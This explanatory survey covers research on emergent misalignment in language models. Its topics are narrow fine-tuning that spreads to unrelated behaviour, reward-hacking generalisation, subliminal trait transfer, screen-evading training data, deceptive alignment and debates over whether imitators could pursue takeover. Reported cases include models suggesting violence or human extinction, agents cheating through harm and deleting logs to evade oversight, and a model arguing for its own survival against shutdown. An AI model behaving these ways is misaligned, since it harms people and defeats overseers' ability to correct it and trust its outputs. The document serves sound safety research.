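A supplier that labels conversations by who led them knows where each example came from, but not everything the software will learn from it. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. The model can do the narrow task exactly as the examples show and still behave worse elsewhere. This differs from shortcut learning, in which a system learns the wrong rule for its own task.

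### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for code and the assistant wrote code with a security flaw without mentioning it. This was ordinary supervised training, so the loss measured only how well the model predicted the assistant's replies.

According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), when the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

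The best-known figure for the effect, 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better measure of how often the model misbehaved.

Two controls help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce the effect. In the other control, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had openly asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the result.

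The loss did not prevent the change in the model's answers to unrelated questions. It did not depend on those answers, but the same parameters produce them, so training could alter them without increasing the loss.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result with GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, using two random seeds. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and another language model rated the completions. One of the sentences was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

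Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were significantly worse with both seeds after training on insecure code. Both have over 200 billion parameters. Three more models were worse with only one seed.

The misalignment also appeared late in training. After 8 of 40 training steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task but showed no significant misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. In the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions were unavailable, a lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of task performance.

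Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. They may often be right for a developer who tests for it. But the last safe training step ranged from 8 to 36, so the developer has to run those tests during training. The tests can also miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one answer in 1,000, a sample of 720 answers has a 49% chance of containing no example.

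The two in 12 figure is for insecure code, which seems to be a fairly weak cause. Early stopping worked less often when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on medical data, where it avoided overgeneralisation in 67% of cases. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) produced broad misalignment in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters by training them on bad advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries.

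A single misalignment score can obscure which behaviours have changed. Suppose the score is an average across eight behaviours. If one model's rate of deception rises by 16 percentage points and nothing else changes, while another model gets two points worse on all eight behaviours, both scores rise by two points. The two models would nevertheless cause different problems in a hospital.

Domingues and colleagues therefore built a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, dangerous advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They tested eight open models with 13 fine-tuning datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, and checked whether a model had simply become less capable. The control models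 showed almost no misalignment. Models with similar scores on the original eight questions often misbehaved in quite different ways.

The two studies cover each other's weaknesses. Schreiber and Goldstein used a second seed, which showed how much chance matters. Domingues and colleagues could not measure this because they trained each model only once on each dataset, but their benchmark can detect a change in one behaviour that an overall average would hide.

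### Why narrow training spreads

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, a pattern of behaviour the model already learned from the many people and characters in its training text. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such patterns in the model's internal activity. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the original experiment, told 80,000 Hours that researchers could turn "evil" up or down like a knob, and that a model sometimes wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes research that traced persona features to pretraining documents.

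Another explanation is that the model learns from the intent the examples imply. A simple calculation shows how this could work together with a persona. Suppose the model initially gives a 1% chance that the writer of some code is malicious, and that a malicious writer includes an unmentioned flaw half the time and a careful writer 1% of the time. One flawed example raises the chance of a malicious writer to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. But if the user asked for the flaw, both kinds of writer would include it, so the chance stays at 1%. A good predictor of text has to pick up clues about who is writing, although training does not carry out this calculation explicitly.

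The control with open requests supports this account, and so does a training method called inoculation prompting. Developers add to the training examples an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, then omit that instruction when people use the model. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the method cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of it back. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* found that simple instructions failed with more realistic examples of cheating, and that only instructions close to the ones used to generate the examples prevented misalignment.

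A third account concerns the training process. To give bad medical advice but good advice on everything else, a model has to learn an exception, while giving bad advice on everything may require a simpler change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that the general solution had a lower loss and was more stable than the narrow one, though training could find the narrow solution with an added KL penalty.

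*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment grew as the training loss fell in most of its experiments. None of the learning-rate changes it tested produced a model that had learned the bad examples equally well but behaved much better elsewhere. These results fit Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that longer training makes things worse, but give less reason to expect a clear point at which training can safely stop.

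Zhang and colleagues also trained models on human-written chemistry answers from a website. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment than the highest-rated ones, but even the highest-rated caused some. Further training can evidently weaken a model's earlier safety training even when the examples are good, so a study that compares a fine-tuned model only with its starting point may overstate how much misalignment the content of the examples caused.

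The persona account has drawn the most direct criticism. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Fine-tuned models tended to give worse answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no general misalignment direction that carried over between fine-tuned models, whereas *Follow the Gradient* describes work in which different fine-tuned models converged on a shared direction.

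Askin and colleagues also found that similarity matters, especially between tasks. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring would be more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone about finance than when summarising a medical text. That is hard to explain if training simply gives the model a worse character, although some tasks also leave more room for bad behaviour than others.

The accounts may describe different parts of one process. Implied intent best explains why openly requested code did less harm, while the training-process account explains why more training does more harm. Domingues and colleagues note that each account is based on different models, data and training settings, so nobody has yet compared them fairly.

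### Learning to cheat from harmless cheating

Schreiber and Goldstein report that training a model on examples less serious than hidden security flaws can cause broad misalignment. The examples come from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset built by Taylor and colleagues in which an assistant games the stated marking criterion of a low-stakes task, such as writing a poem. The effect was weak or absent in two Qwen models.

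*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether small cheats lead to larger ones. Its 8,993 invented tasks describe how an AI agent will be scored, and many leave the agent a way to cheat. In one task, an agent flies a drone through a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for every hot spot in its images. The agent can raise its score by lighting new fires with the drone's torch and deleting the evidence from the flight log.

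After supervised training on successful cheats that did only minor harm, GPT-4.1 cheated successfully on 78% of tasks where cheating required serious harm, up from 28%. Training it only on tasks without oversight raised its rate of cheating from 23% to 50% on tasks where cheating required evading oversight. All the tasks had a similar structure and spelled out the scoring rules, so the model may have learned partly to look for loopholes in this kind of prompt. The experiment still shows that examples that do little harm can teach a habit that is harmful elsewhere.

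A small number of examples may be enough to teach a model to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, a model can solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of their supervised training data showed tampering.

Removing every example of cheating does not necessarily solve the problem. Azarbal describes a test of this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*:

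1. A model wrote solutions to coding problems under an instruction that encouraged it to cheat on the tests.
2. The researchers kept only honest solutions.
3. They removed the instruction and trained a model on the honest solutions, together with the reasoning that led to them.

GPT-4o cheated more after training on a dataset of 146 examples, even though each solution in it was honest. The researchers checked many of the examples by hand and removed two or three cheats that the automatic check had missed. The cause was probably the reasoning in the examples. Half of them mentioned a test case, 32% stated an aim to pass the tests, and 20% identified one of the tests as wrong. Training on these examples made the model more likely to reason this way.

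The result depended on how often the model cheated before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already cheated often, and training on the same kind of data reduced their cheating. But every model cheated more after this training than after training that kept the original instruction in place. A useful next experiment would be to train on the solutions without the reasoning, which would show how much of the effect came from the solutions themselves.

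### Traits in unrelated data

Training examples can pass on a trait that doesn't appear in their content. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. Anthropic reported that a student came to prefer owls after training on number sequences that an owl-preferring teacher had generated. Misalignment could also pass through harmless-looking data. The researchers called this effect subliminal learning and found that it happened only when the teacher and student had the same base model.

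A model with two parameters, x and y, shows why the shared starting point matters. Let its score for a certain number be x + y and its score for owls be y, and let both parameters start at 0. Training the teacher to score owls higher raises y to 1, which also raises its number score to 1. The student also starts with both parameters at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number score. Gradient descent changes x and y equally, so both end at 0.5, and the student's owl score rises to 0.5 even though none of its training examples were about owls.

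If a different model has a number score of x − y, fitting a score of 1 moves x to 0.5 and y to −0.5, which lowers its owl score. The numbers carry information about the change in the teacher, but a student picks up the trait only if its parameters have similar effects to the teacher's.

Askin and colleagues showed that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment even when the student trains on its own writing. The student answered harmless prompts, and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token the student had written. The misalignment passed more strongly this way than when the student trained on text from the teacher. The training text affected how much misalignment passed to the student, while the teacher largely determined which tasks and subjects it affected. An aligned teacher could also make a misaligned student aligned again.

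Filtering the text is therefore a poor defence if the teacher model is misaligned. This matters to the supplier of the hospital's software if it used a language model to tidy the nurses' replies or write extra examples, especially if that model and the software share a base model. Records in the nurses' own words do not carry this risk, because no teacher model produced them.

### What documents about AI teach an AI

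Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, may also affect how it later behaves as an assistant. Some of that text describes AI systems deceiving people or seizing power. A model that learns from it how AI assistants typically behave may then behave the same way when its prompt describes it as one.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on similar text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more trained with extra synthetic documents, about 1% of their training text, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then chose between an aligned action and a misaligned one in 4,174 scenarios, where the misaligned action would help it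 gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue similar ends. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the rest.

These are the shares of misaligned choices before any later training:

| Training text | Scenarios like those in the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
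| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% matters more than the fall from 45% to 9%, because it was measured on scenarios that the training documents were not written for. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it is easier. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last 10% of base-model training. Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability by at most four percentage points.

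Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised training on conversations, followed by DPO. Much of the difference between the models remained. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added documents about aligned AI.

The bad examples had a less predictable effect. After the later training, the model whose pretraining included documents about misaligned AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train away from it. The models are small, and choosing an action from two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The experiment is good evidence that pretraining text influences later behaviour,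 but the percentages may not hold for larger models.

### Why checking each example is not enough

Developers commonly screen each training example for harmful content. Anthropic tested a screen similar to those it uses in production as one of several defences. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass the screen but make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen and, given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The test showed that a dataset can pass screening and still teach bad behaviour, although the setup favoured the attacker and nobody deployed the resulting models.

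A larger problem with checking examples separately is that their effects depend on the rest of the dataset. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its replies, which contained numbers but no German. They then trained another copy of the original model on these replies, and it never answered Michael in German.

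Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 number sequences that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. After training on the mixture, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never did so for anyone else. Training on only the original 5,000 examples for the same number of steps had no such effect, so longer training was not the reason.

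The extra examples worked because they settled an ambiguity. In the first dataset, the trait could go with the number task or with the name, because the two always appeared together. Let u be how strongly the model links the trait to the task and v how strongly it links it to the name. Clarke and colleagues describe a simple regression that, for closely matching clean data, amounts to minimising

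n_p · (1 − u − v)² + (a + n_c) · u² + c · v²

Here n_p is the number of examples that carry the trait, and the first term pushes u + v towards 1. The n_c clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so they push u towards 0. The constants a and c set the penalties for changing the original model. The task is a much larger feature of each example than the name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change, which is why a is smaller than c.

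An ordinary chat with Michael contains the name but not the task, so v determines how much of the trait appears there. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

v = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Clarke and colleagues use a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 trait-carrying examples and no clean ones, v is 0.03, and adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76. The formula matches the general pattern, but it cannot explain why one model learned the trait from 50,000 trait-carrying examples and no clean data.

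The effect also occurred without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues used School of Reward Hacks with an instruction that openly asked the model to satisfy the grading script. When every example was a cheat, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When 80% of the examples were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction, the figure rose to 15.7%, though it stayed at about 4.5% under the ordinary instruction. These rates come from the worst point in each run. Testing the cheating examples alone, or the finished model only under its usual instruction, would have missed most of the problem.

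Clean data can strengthen a bad trait, but some studies have found that they weaken it or have little effect. In experiments by Clarke and colleagues, clean examples strengthened the trait most when they closely resembled the bad ones, while general instruction data had little or no effect. These experiments used small models and data built to produce the effect.

Better methods account for an example's effect on the model as well as its content. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's misalignment, and reports that these estimates can identify the examples that increase it. It also cites work in which filtering realistic training datasets reduced misalignment. These methods need a measure of the bad behaviour, so they are less useful against a trait that nobody has thought to test for.

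Suppose one of the hospital's clinics had a target of answering every message within an hour, and its nurses often met it by sending only "We are looking into this." Each reply is polite and harmless, so a reviewer would probably pass it. But software trained on these replies might also learn other ways to meet targets at patients' expense, such as marking unresolved cases as closed. If the other clinics' records contain no such replies, the software might do this only when the first clinic's name appears in a message.

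The supplier can test for this by sending the software identical messages under each clinic's name, including messages about matters the target never covered. It can also train a second version without that clinic's records and compare the two. Removing clinic names from the training data might also help, since removing users' names eliminated the German answers in all nine settings that Clarke and colleagues tried. The software could still learn to send empty replies, but it would have one fewer cue for sending them only where nobody is testing.

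## Whether an imitator or predictor could come to pursue goals

Several researchers have argued that training a system only to imitate or predict people could lead it to pursue goals, which would be harder to detect and stop than a learned habit. For example, if software closes cases early whenever it sees one clinic's name, the supplier could probably end the habit by removing the name. Software with the goal of closing cases would look for another way to close them.

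### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained model that does such a search itself. The definition depends on how the system works inside. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably, because it does not search for ways to do so.

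Training will favour a learned optimiser only if searching lowers the loss, which it might when the system has to predict people who plan. Suppose a model predicts a strong chess player's moves. Most positions after the opening are new, so memorised games are of limited use, and the model would predict better if it looked ahead as the player does. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour may require a process similar to human judgement, including motives for choosing one thing over another.

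They also give a toy model of when search pays. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the range of behaviours still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each needing different behaviour. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation, and it divides the rest equally. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

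As an illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x².

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with the best search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 50.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 10 |

Search is more useful when situations are more varied, and human writing is extremely varied. But a limit on computation per output favours memorised rules, because search takes more computation than applying a rule.

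A model can look ahead in a chess game to predict a player's moves without having the goal of winning, because it uses the search to work out what the player will do. The danger would come from a search directed at something other than prediction.

### The case that imitators are safe

Cohen and Hutter, in a 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, begin by arguing that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not take control and then let humanity die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human and easy to tell apart from one, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

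The argument covers only extinction, not whether an imitator would do a job such as nursing well. Within that scope, it puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. Cohen and Hutter restate six opposing arguments in their own words and answer them. Some of the originals made modest claims. For example, Paul Christiano thinks his argument is possibly correct, and Gwern Branwen thought his scenario plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

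### A subroutine that directs attention

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that making good predictions could itself give rise to a dangerous goal. Cohen and Hutter set out the argument like this:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
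4. Most goals are easiest to achieve by first gaining control over humanity and using all available resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognise this and seek control.

They dispute the last two steps. Taking over the world is a long project, while the prediction is due as soon as the calculation ends. The subroutine would also need a model of what its choices do. It could use a narrow model, in which a choice affects only the current calculation, or a broad one, in which the calculation runs on a computer on Earth and a choice might affect the outside world, perhaps by disturbing the hardware. Both models fit its experience equally well, because no choice has ever had a visible outside effect before the calculation finished. The narrow model is simpler, so the subroutine should rely on it.

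The idealised predictors that these debates often assume strongly favour simpler hypotheses. A hypothesis that takes k more bits to describe than another starts with 2^(−k) times the other's weight, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely at the start. Evidence that fits both hypotheses equally never changes that ratio.

One objection is that a good predictor of people already needs a detailed model of Earth, including its computers, so the broad model adds almost nothing to the description. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner has to compare actions it might take, most of which it will never take. A description of Earth includes only the action that happens, so linking every hypothetical action to the right part of the right computer takes additional description, however good the model of Earth is.

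Their reply is convincing for a system whose work ends with a prediction. It is less convincing if developers later train the system on records of what happened after people or programs acted on its outputs, because the narrow model explains those records less well.

### A hypothesis planted by simulated beings

Christiano's 2016 argument concerns a predictor powerful enough to evaluate very complicated explanations of its data. It favours explanations that reproduce all of that data. One of them might be a universe whose inhabitants suspect that predictors elsewhere are simulating them. The inhabitants broadcast streams of data copied from other worlds, chosen partly at random. If a stream happens to match the recorded behaviour of people on Earth, the inhabitants become a possible source of the predictor's data.

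The beings can then deliberately insert an output that no human would have produced, at a moment that suits them. The predictor repeats it as a forecast, and people who act on that forecast might build an AI that serves the beings. Broadcasting may take few of their resources. "Intelligent beings pursuing their interests" is also a short description, so the hypothesis might start with considerable weight.

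Cohen and Hutter think the argument is flawed because the beings would need luck to pick Earth from all the worlds worth influencing, and then to pick the place on Earth where the data were collected. A simpler hypothesis is that the data come directly from a random world worth influencing. That hypothesis also has to specify Earth and the place, so these requirements don't change the relative probability of the two.

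Let D be the number of bits needed to define worlds worth influencing, and B the number needed to describe beings who would decide to broadcast samples of them. The hypothesis with the beings gets 2^(D − B) times the weight of the plainer hypothesis without them. Cohen and Hutter expect B to be larger, because intelligent beings would not inevitably pursue a scheme with such an abstract and unverifiable payoff. If B is larger by 30 bits, the hypothesis with the beings gets about a billionth of the weight of the plainer one. They add that if the beings were the simpler explanation, we should believe they are behind our own experiences too.

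Nobody can calculate D or B, so the disagreement depends on judging which description is shorter. Cohen and Hutter seem to have the stronger case, though they report struggling to get clarity on one of their main points in later conversations with Christiano. The argument also assumes a predictor that can weigh explanations containing whole civilisations, which is very different from adjusting a neural network in small steps.

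### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for a learned optimiser that does well in training only because doing so protects a different goal. In their example, a robot on a 3 × 3 grid makes five attempts at a task. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. Developers can change the robot only after the first and second attempts. If it goes to B on the first attempt, they will change its goal to A, and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A on the first two attempts, it can go to B on the remaining three.

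They list three conditions for this to happen:

- The optimiser's goal must extend beyond the next change to its parameters.
- It must be able to model what training is selecting for.
- It must expect the threat of modification to end.

In the argument that an imitator could come to pursue goals, one part of the network predicts what a human would do and another part, a planner, controls whether the network outputs that prediction. The planner lets the prediction through throughout training, then outputs something else afterwards. The network's training loss is therefore as low as that of a network that only imitates, and the two can't be told apart using the training data.

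Cohen and Hutter point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about imitators. They also object that the planner would need to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth, that its outputs during training change its parameters, and that its later outputs will affect the world, though none of these beliefs is necessary for predicting people. They add that a planner could predict people just as well with a model in which nothing exists after the current calculation.

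Their other objection is that the planner does nothing useful during training. It only approves what the imitating part produces, so a constant "yes" would do as well. Training should therefore replace the planner or reuse its parameters for something that helps. For example, many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step unless the loss gradient offsets it. At 0.01% per step, a parameter that does nothing to lower the loss falls to 37% of its original size after 10,000 steps and to under 1% after 50,000.

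Hubinger and colleagues had suggested, on the contrary, that a deceptive optimiser's real goal may "crystallise" once the optimiser cooperates fully. The goal then no longer affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change. Which outcome is likelier depends on whether unused parts of the model survive training. Cohen and Hutter say that their argument is not conclusive, and acknowledge that the planner might depend on parameters that the imitating part also needs, which would complicate their case.

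The argument that a system would lack the beliefs it needs to deceive is weaker for language models, because their training text explains how developers train language models. But a planner that knew this would still need a goal that extended past the next training update. Hubinger and colleagues thought such goals most likely where training encourages them, for instance because actions in one episode affect later ones. With fixed data, an output on one example cannot change the next example, so training does not encourage such goals. This is the strongest reason to expect less deception from imitators than from systems trained on rewards.

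In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) think that training language models on prediction is relatively unlikely to produce deceptive agents. They describe prediction as the easiest case they know of for getting a model to adopt its training objective, because that objective is so simple.

### Optimal planners, stories and simulated reasoning

David Krueger's 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* starts from the idea that a good imitator of planners will learn to plan but will get the details slightly wrong. For example, the imitator might infer that a person plans without limit when the person only plans a limited number of steps ahead. Krueger said he was very uncertain about the problem and noted that such mistakes might be fairly harmless.

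Cohen and Hutter respond to the argument that an imitator would learn to "achieve this optimally" because that rule is simpler than "achieve this as a human would", and that the optimal way to achieve most things involves taking control of humanity. They reply that no human has ever behaved optimally in that sense, and that a predictor has to fit all of its data. Suppose the optimal planner is simpler than a human-like planner by 40 bits, which gives it prior odds of about a trillion to one. If the optimal planner gives each recorded human action a probability of 1% and the human-like planner gives it 50%, each action shifts the odds towards the human-like planner by a factor of 50, so eight actions are enough to outweigh the optimal planner's initial advantage.

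Krueger thought this kind of reply was very good, but answered that neural networks do not weigh every hypothesis from the start. A network might suddenly discover planning and learn the limits of human planning only later, leaving a dangerous period in between. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced learning algorithm will probably make any small change that helps an explanation fit better. A dangerous period could still occur, but an imitator trained on fixed recordings takes no actions during it, so the risk arises mainly if someone deploys a half-trained version. A planner whose horizon is only slightly too long is more likely to survive training, since it predicts almost the same actions as a human-like one.

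In Branwen's 2022 story, a text predictor comes to believe that its recent outputs belong to the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and it continues that origin story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor would be imitating a human author, who can write that a character took over the world but does not know how to do it.

In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain that kind of reasoning. The worry is that this reasoning would lead to the conclusion that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter compare such reasoning to a function that takes a goal, some possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. A plan to manufacture computers might begin with sending emails, but no computers get built unless something sends those emails.

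### Situations no human has been in

Critics of the simple argument say that no human has controlled humanity because no human has been able to. History therefore provides little evidence of what people would do with such power, and an imitator that had it would have no human examples to follow. Someone can accept this criticism and still think imitators are safe because they will not be powerful enough to take control. But that is a different argument, and it gets weaker as systems become more capable.

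Defenders answer that very few people would want extinction, that people usually gain power gradually, and that many imitators would limit what any one of them could do. These predictions are plausible, but they concern untested conditions. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, one participant worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

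A low average loss is weak evidence that an imitator will act as a human would in rare situations. Suppose one in a billion training examples involves a situation that offers enormous power, and the imitator gives the human action in those examples a probability of one in a million. The loss on each such example is 13.8, but the average loss rises by only 0.000000014. Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator will be good at imitation, but a low average loss cannot establish this for situations that rarely appear in the training data.

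Some plans for using imitators would deliberately create unusual circumstances. *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* proposes running a faithful simulation of a human researcher faster and faster, until it is in effect superhuman. But no one in the training data has lived at a thousand times normal speed. The post also says that someone would still have to work out how the simulation could improve itself safely.

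### Copying someone who keeps learning

In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Steven Byrnes questions whether imitation can copy the way people learn over months and years. One example is a system that learned to play Atari games by repeatedly changing its parameters. Suppose developers train a second network to predict the first one's moves at every stage, from beginner to expert. When training ends, the second network's parameters stop changing. To keep improving as the first one did, it would have to use its temporary working state to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes.

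Byrnes thinks a language model may imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying an existing subject, but cannot in practice imitate the process by which someone spends years building a new field. Commenters reply that a model can write notes to itself and build on them. Byrnes answers that notes are of little use to a reader who does not already understand the concepts in them.

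Developers could help settle this by training a network on the history of a chess program as it improved to a rating of 2,500, then freezing the network and asking it to continue the improvement to 3,500. That is a large step, since a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent can expect to score about 0.3% of the available points. Sceptics expect the network to fail, while at least one defender of imitation expects future imitators to succeed if they can practise with a simulator of the game.

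If Byrnes is right, developers who want systems that keep learning will have to add another learning process, and the argument that imitators are safe will not apply to those systems. For example, an agent might begin by imitating Pac-Man players who were kind to the ghosts. If it then learned from the game's score, it would soon stop being kind to them.

When an imitator is trained further with reinforcement learning, a common safeguard is to penalise it for moving away from the original model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, find that this penalty does not reliably restrain the agent when the original model is purely predictive. Cohen and Hutter defend imitation, but they warn against assuming that starting from an imitator makes later reinforcement learning safe.

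### An honest prediction of a dangerous author

A predictor can also produce harmful behaviour without having any goal. It continues a text as the likely author would, so if the likely author is a capable agent with harmful aims, an accurate continuation may be harmful.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues treat a prompt as evidence about the world that produced it. They asked a version of GPT-3.5 to continue an article on the future of AI, and the continuation ended with the line "This article was written by an AI writer." The model's later training may have made it more inclined to mention AI. They think models will predict AI authors more often as AI systems write more of the internet and write it better. A similar change has already happened in chess, where a record of an exceptionally strong game almost certainly came from human players in 1990 but from a computer by 2022.

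A calculation shows why asking for excellent work can be risky. Suppose AI systems write 1% of all documents of a certain kind. One human document in a million contains a brilliant solution to some problem, compared with one AI document in a thousand. Given a prompt that implies a brilliant solution, the probability of an AI author is

(0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

If an AI system might have written the document being predicted, and some such systems would use it to manipulate readers, the predictor should give some probability to manipulative text. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues stress that the training data need not contain examples of such an AI, because a good predictor can infer that one might exist. The predictor does not have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, since even a person would be an unsafe adviser if they did their best to write what a malicious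 superintelligence would.

One proposal is to ask the predictor for work that humans would have done without advanced AI. Developers could also label training documents with accurate dates and sources, so that a prompt can specify them. These steps help most when people could plausibly have done the work. The further a request goes beyond human ability, the less likely it is that a human would be the author, so the method is least reliable for the requests where users would gain the most.

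Marks (2024), in *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations*, makes a related distinction between a simulator and what it simulates. An advanced simulator could simulate optimisers that try to affect the real world, even though the simulator itself is not a single persistent agent. Marks thinks these optimisers might also try to gain a larger share of the simulator's capacity, for the same reason that other optimisers seek resources.

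### Turning predictions into actions

Many products now include a program that carries out the model's predicted plan, contrary to what the replies to Branwen and Yudkowsky assume. The program reads the model's text, runs any commands in it, adds the results and runs the model again on the longer text. If the text describes an agent trying to achieve something, the model predicts what that agent would do next, including how it would respond to a setback. The model and the program together then pursue a goal, whether or not the model contains a learned optimiser.

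If an imitator pursues a goal because its text describes one, the goal may last only as long as that text. Deleting the text would remove the goal, unless the program had saved notes or started other copies. Cohen and Hutter can still argue that imitated human authors do not know how to take over the world, but many lesser harms do not need an extraordinary plan. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one of 1,000 actions will be. Once a harmful action occurs, the text describes an agent that has done harm, which makes further harm more likely.

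Whoever writes the program around the model decides which commands that program will run. A limit on those commands works whatever the model predicts, as long as the model cannot bypass the limit.

### What experiments show about human-like drives

There is little direct evidence about whether models trained only to predict text have drives such as self-preservation. The most useful evidence comes from base models that Tice and colleagues tested before any fine-tuning. In one scenario, a model designing its successor can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. The model trained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice at most 45% of the time. This is not evidence of a drive, because the two options appeared in both orders, and a model that chose at random or always picked the first option would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time.

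The 9% result for the model trained with added documents about aligned AI is too far from 50% to come from guessing. The model may have been predicting how an AI assistant would behave, or it may have acquired aims from the text. Its choices between two written options cannot show which.

Fine-tuning on examples can teach a model to argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained on single exchanges in which the assistant treated its continued operation as worth preserving. For example, when asked whether it was alive, the assistant said it was not biologically alive, then explained that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work.

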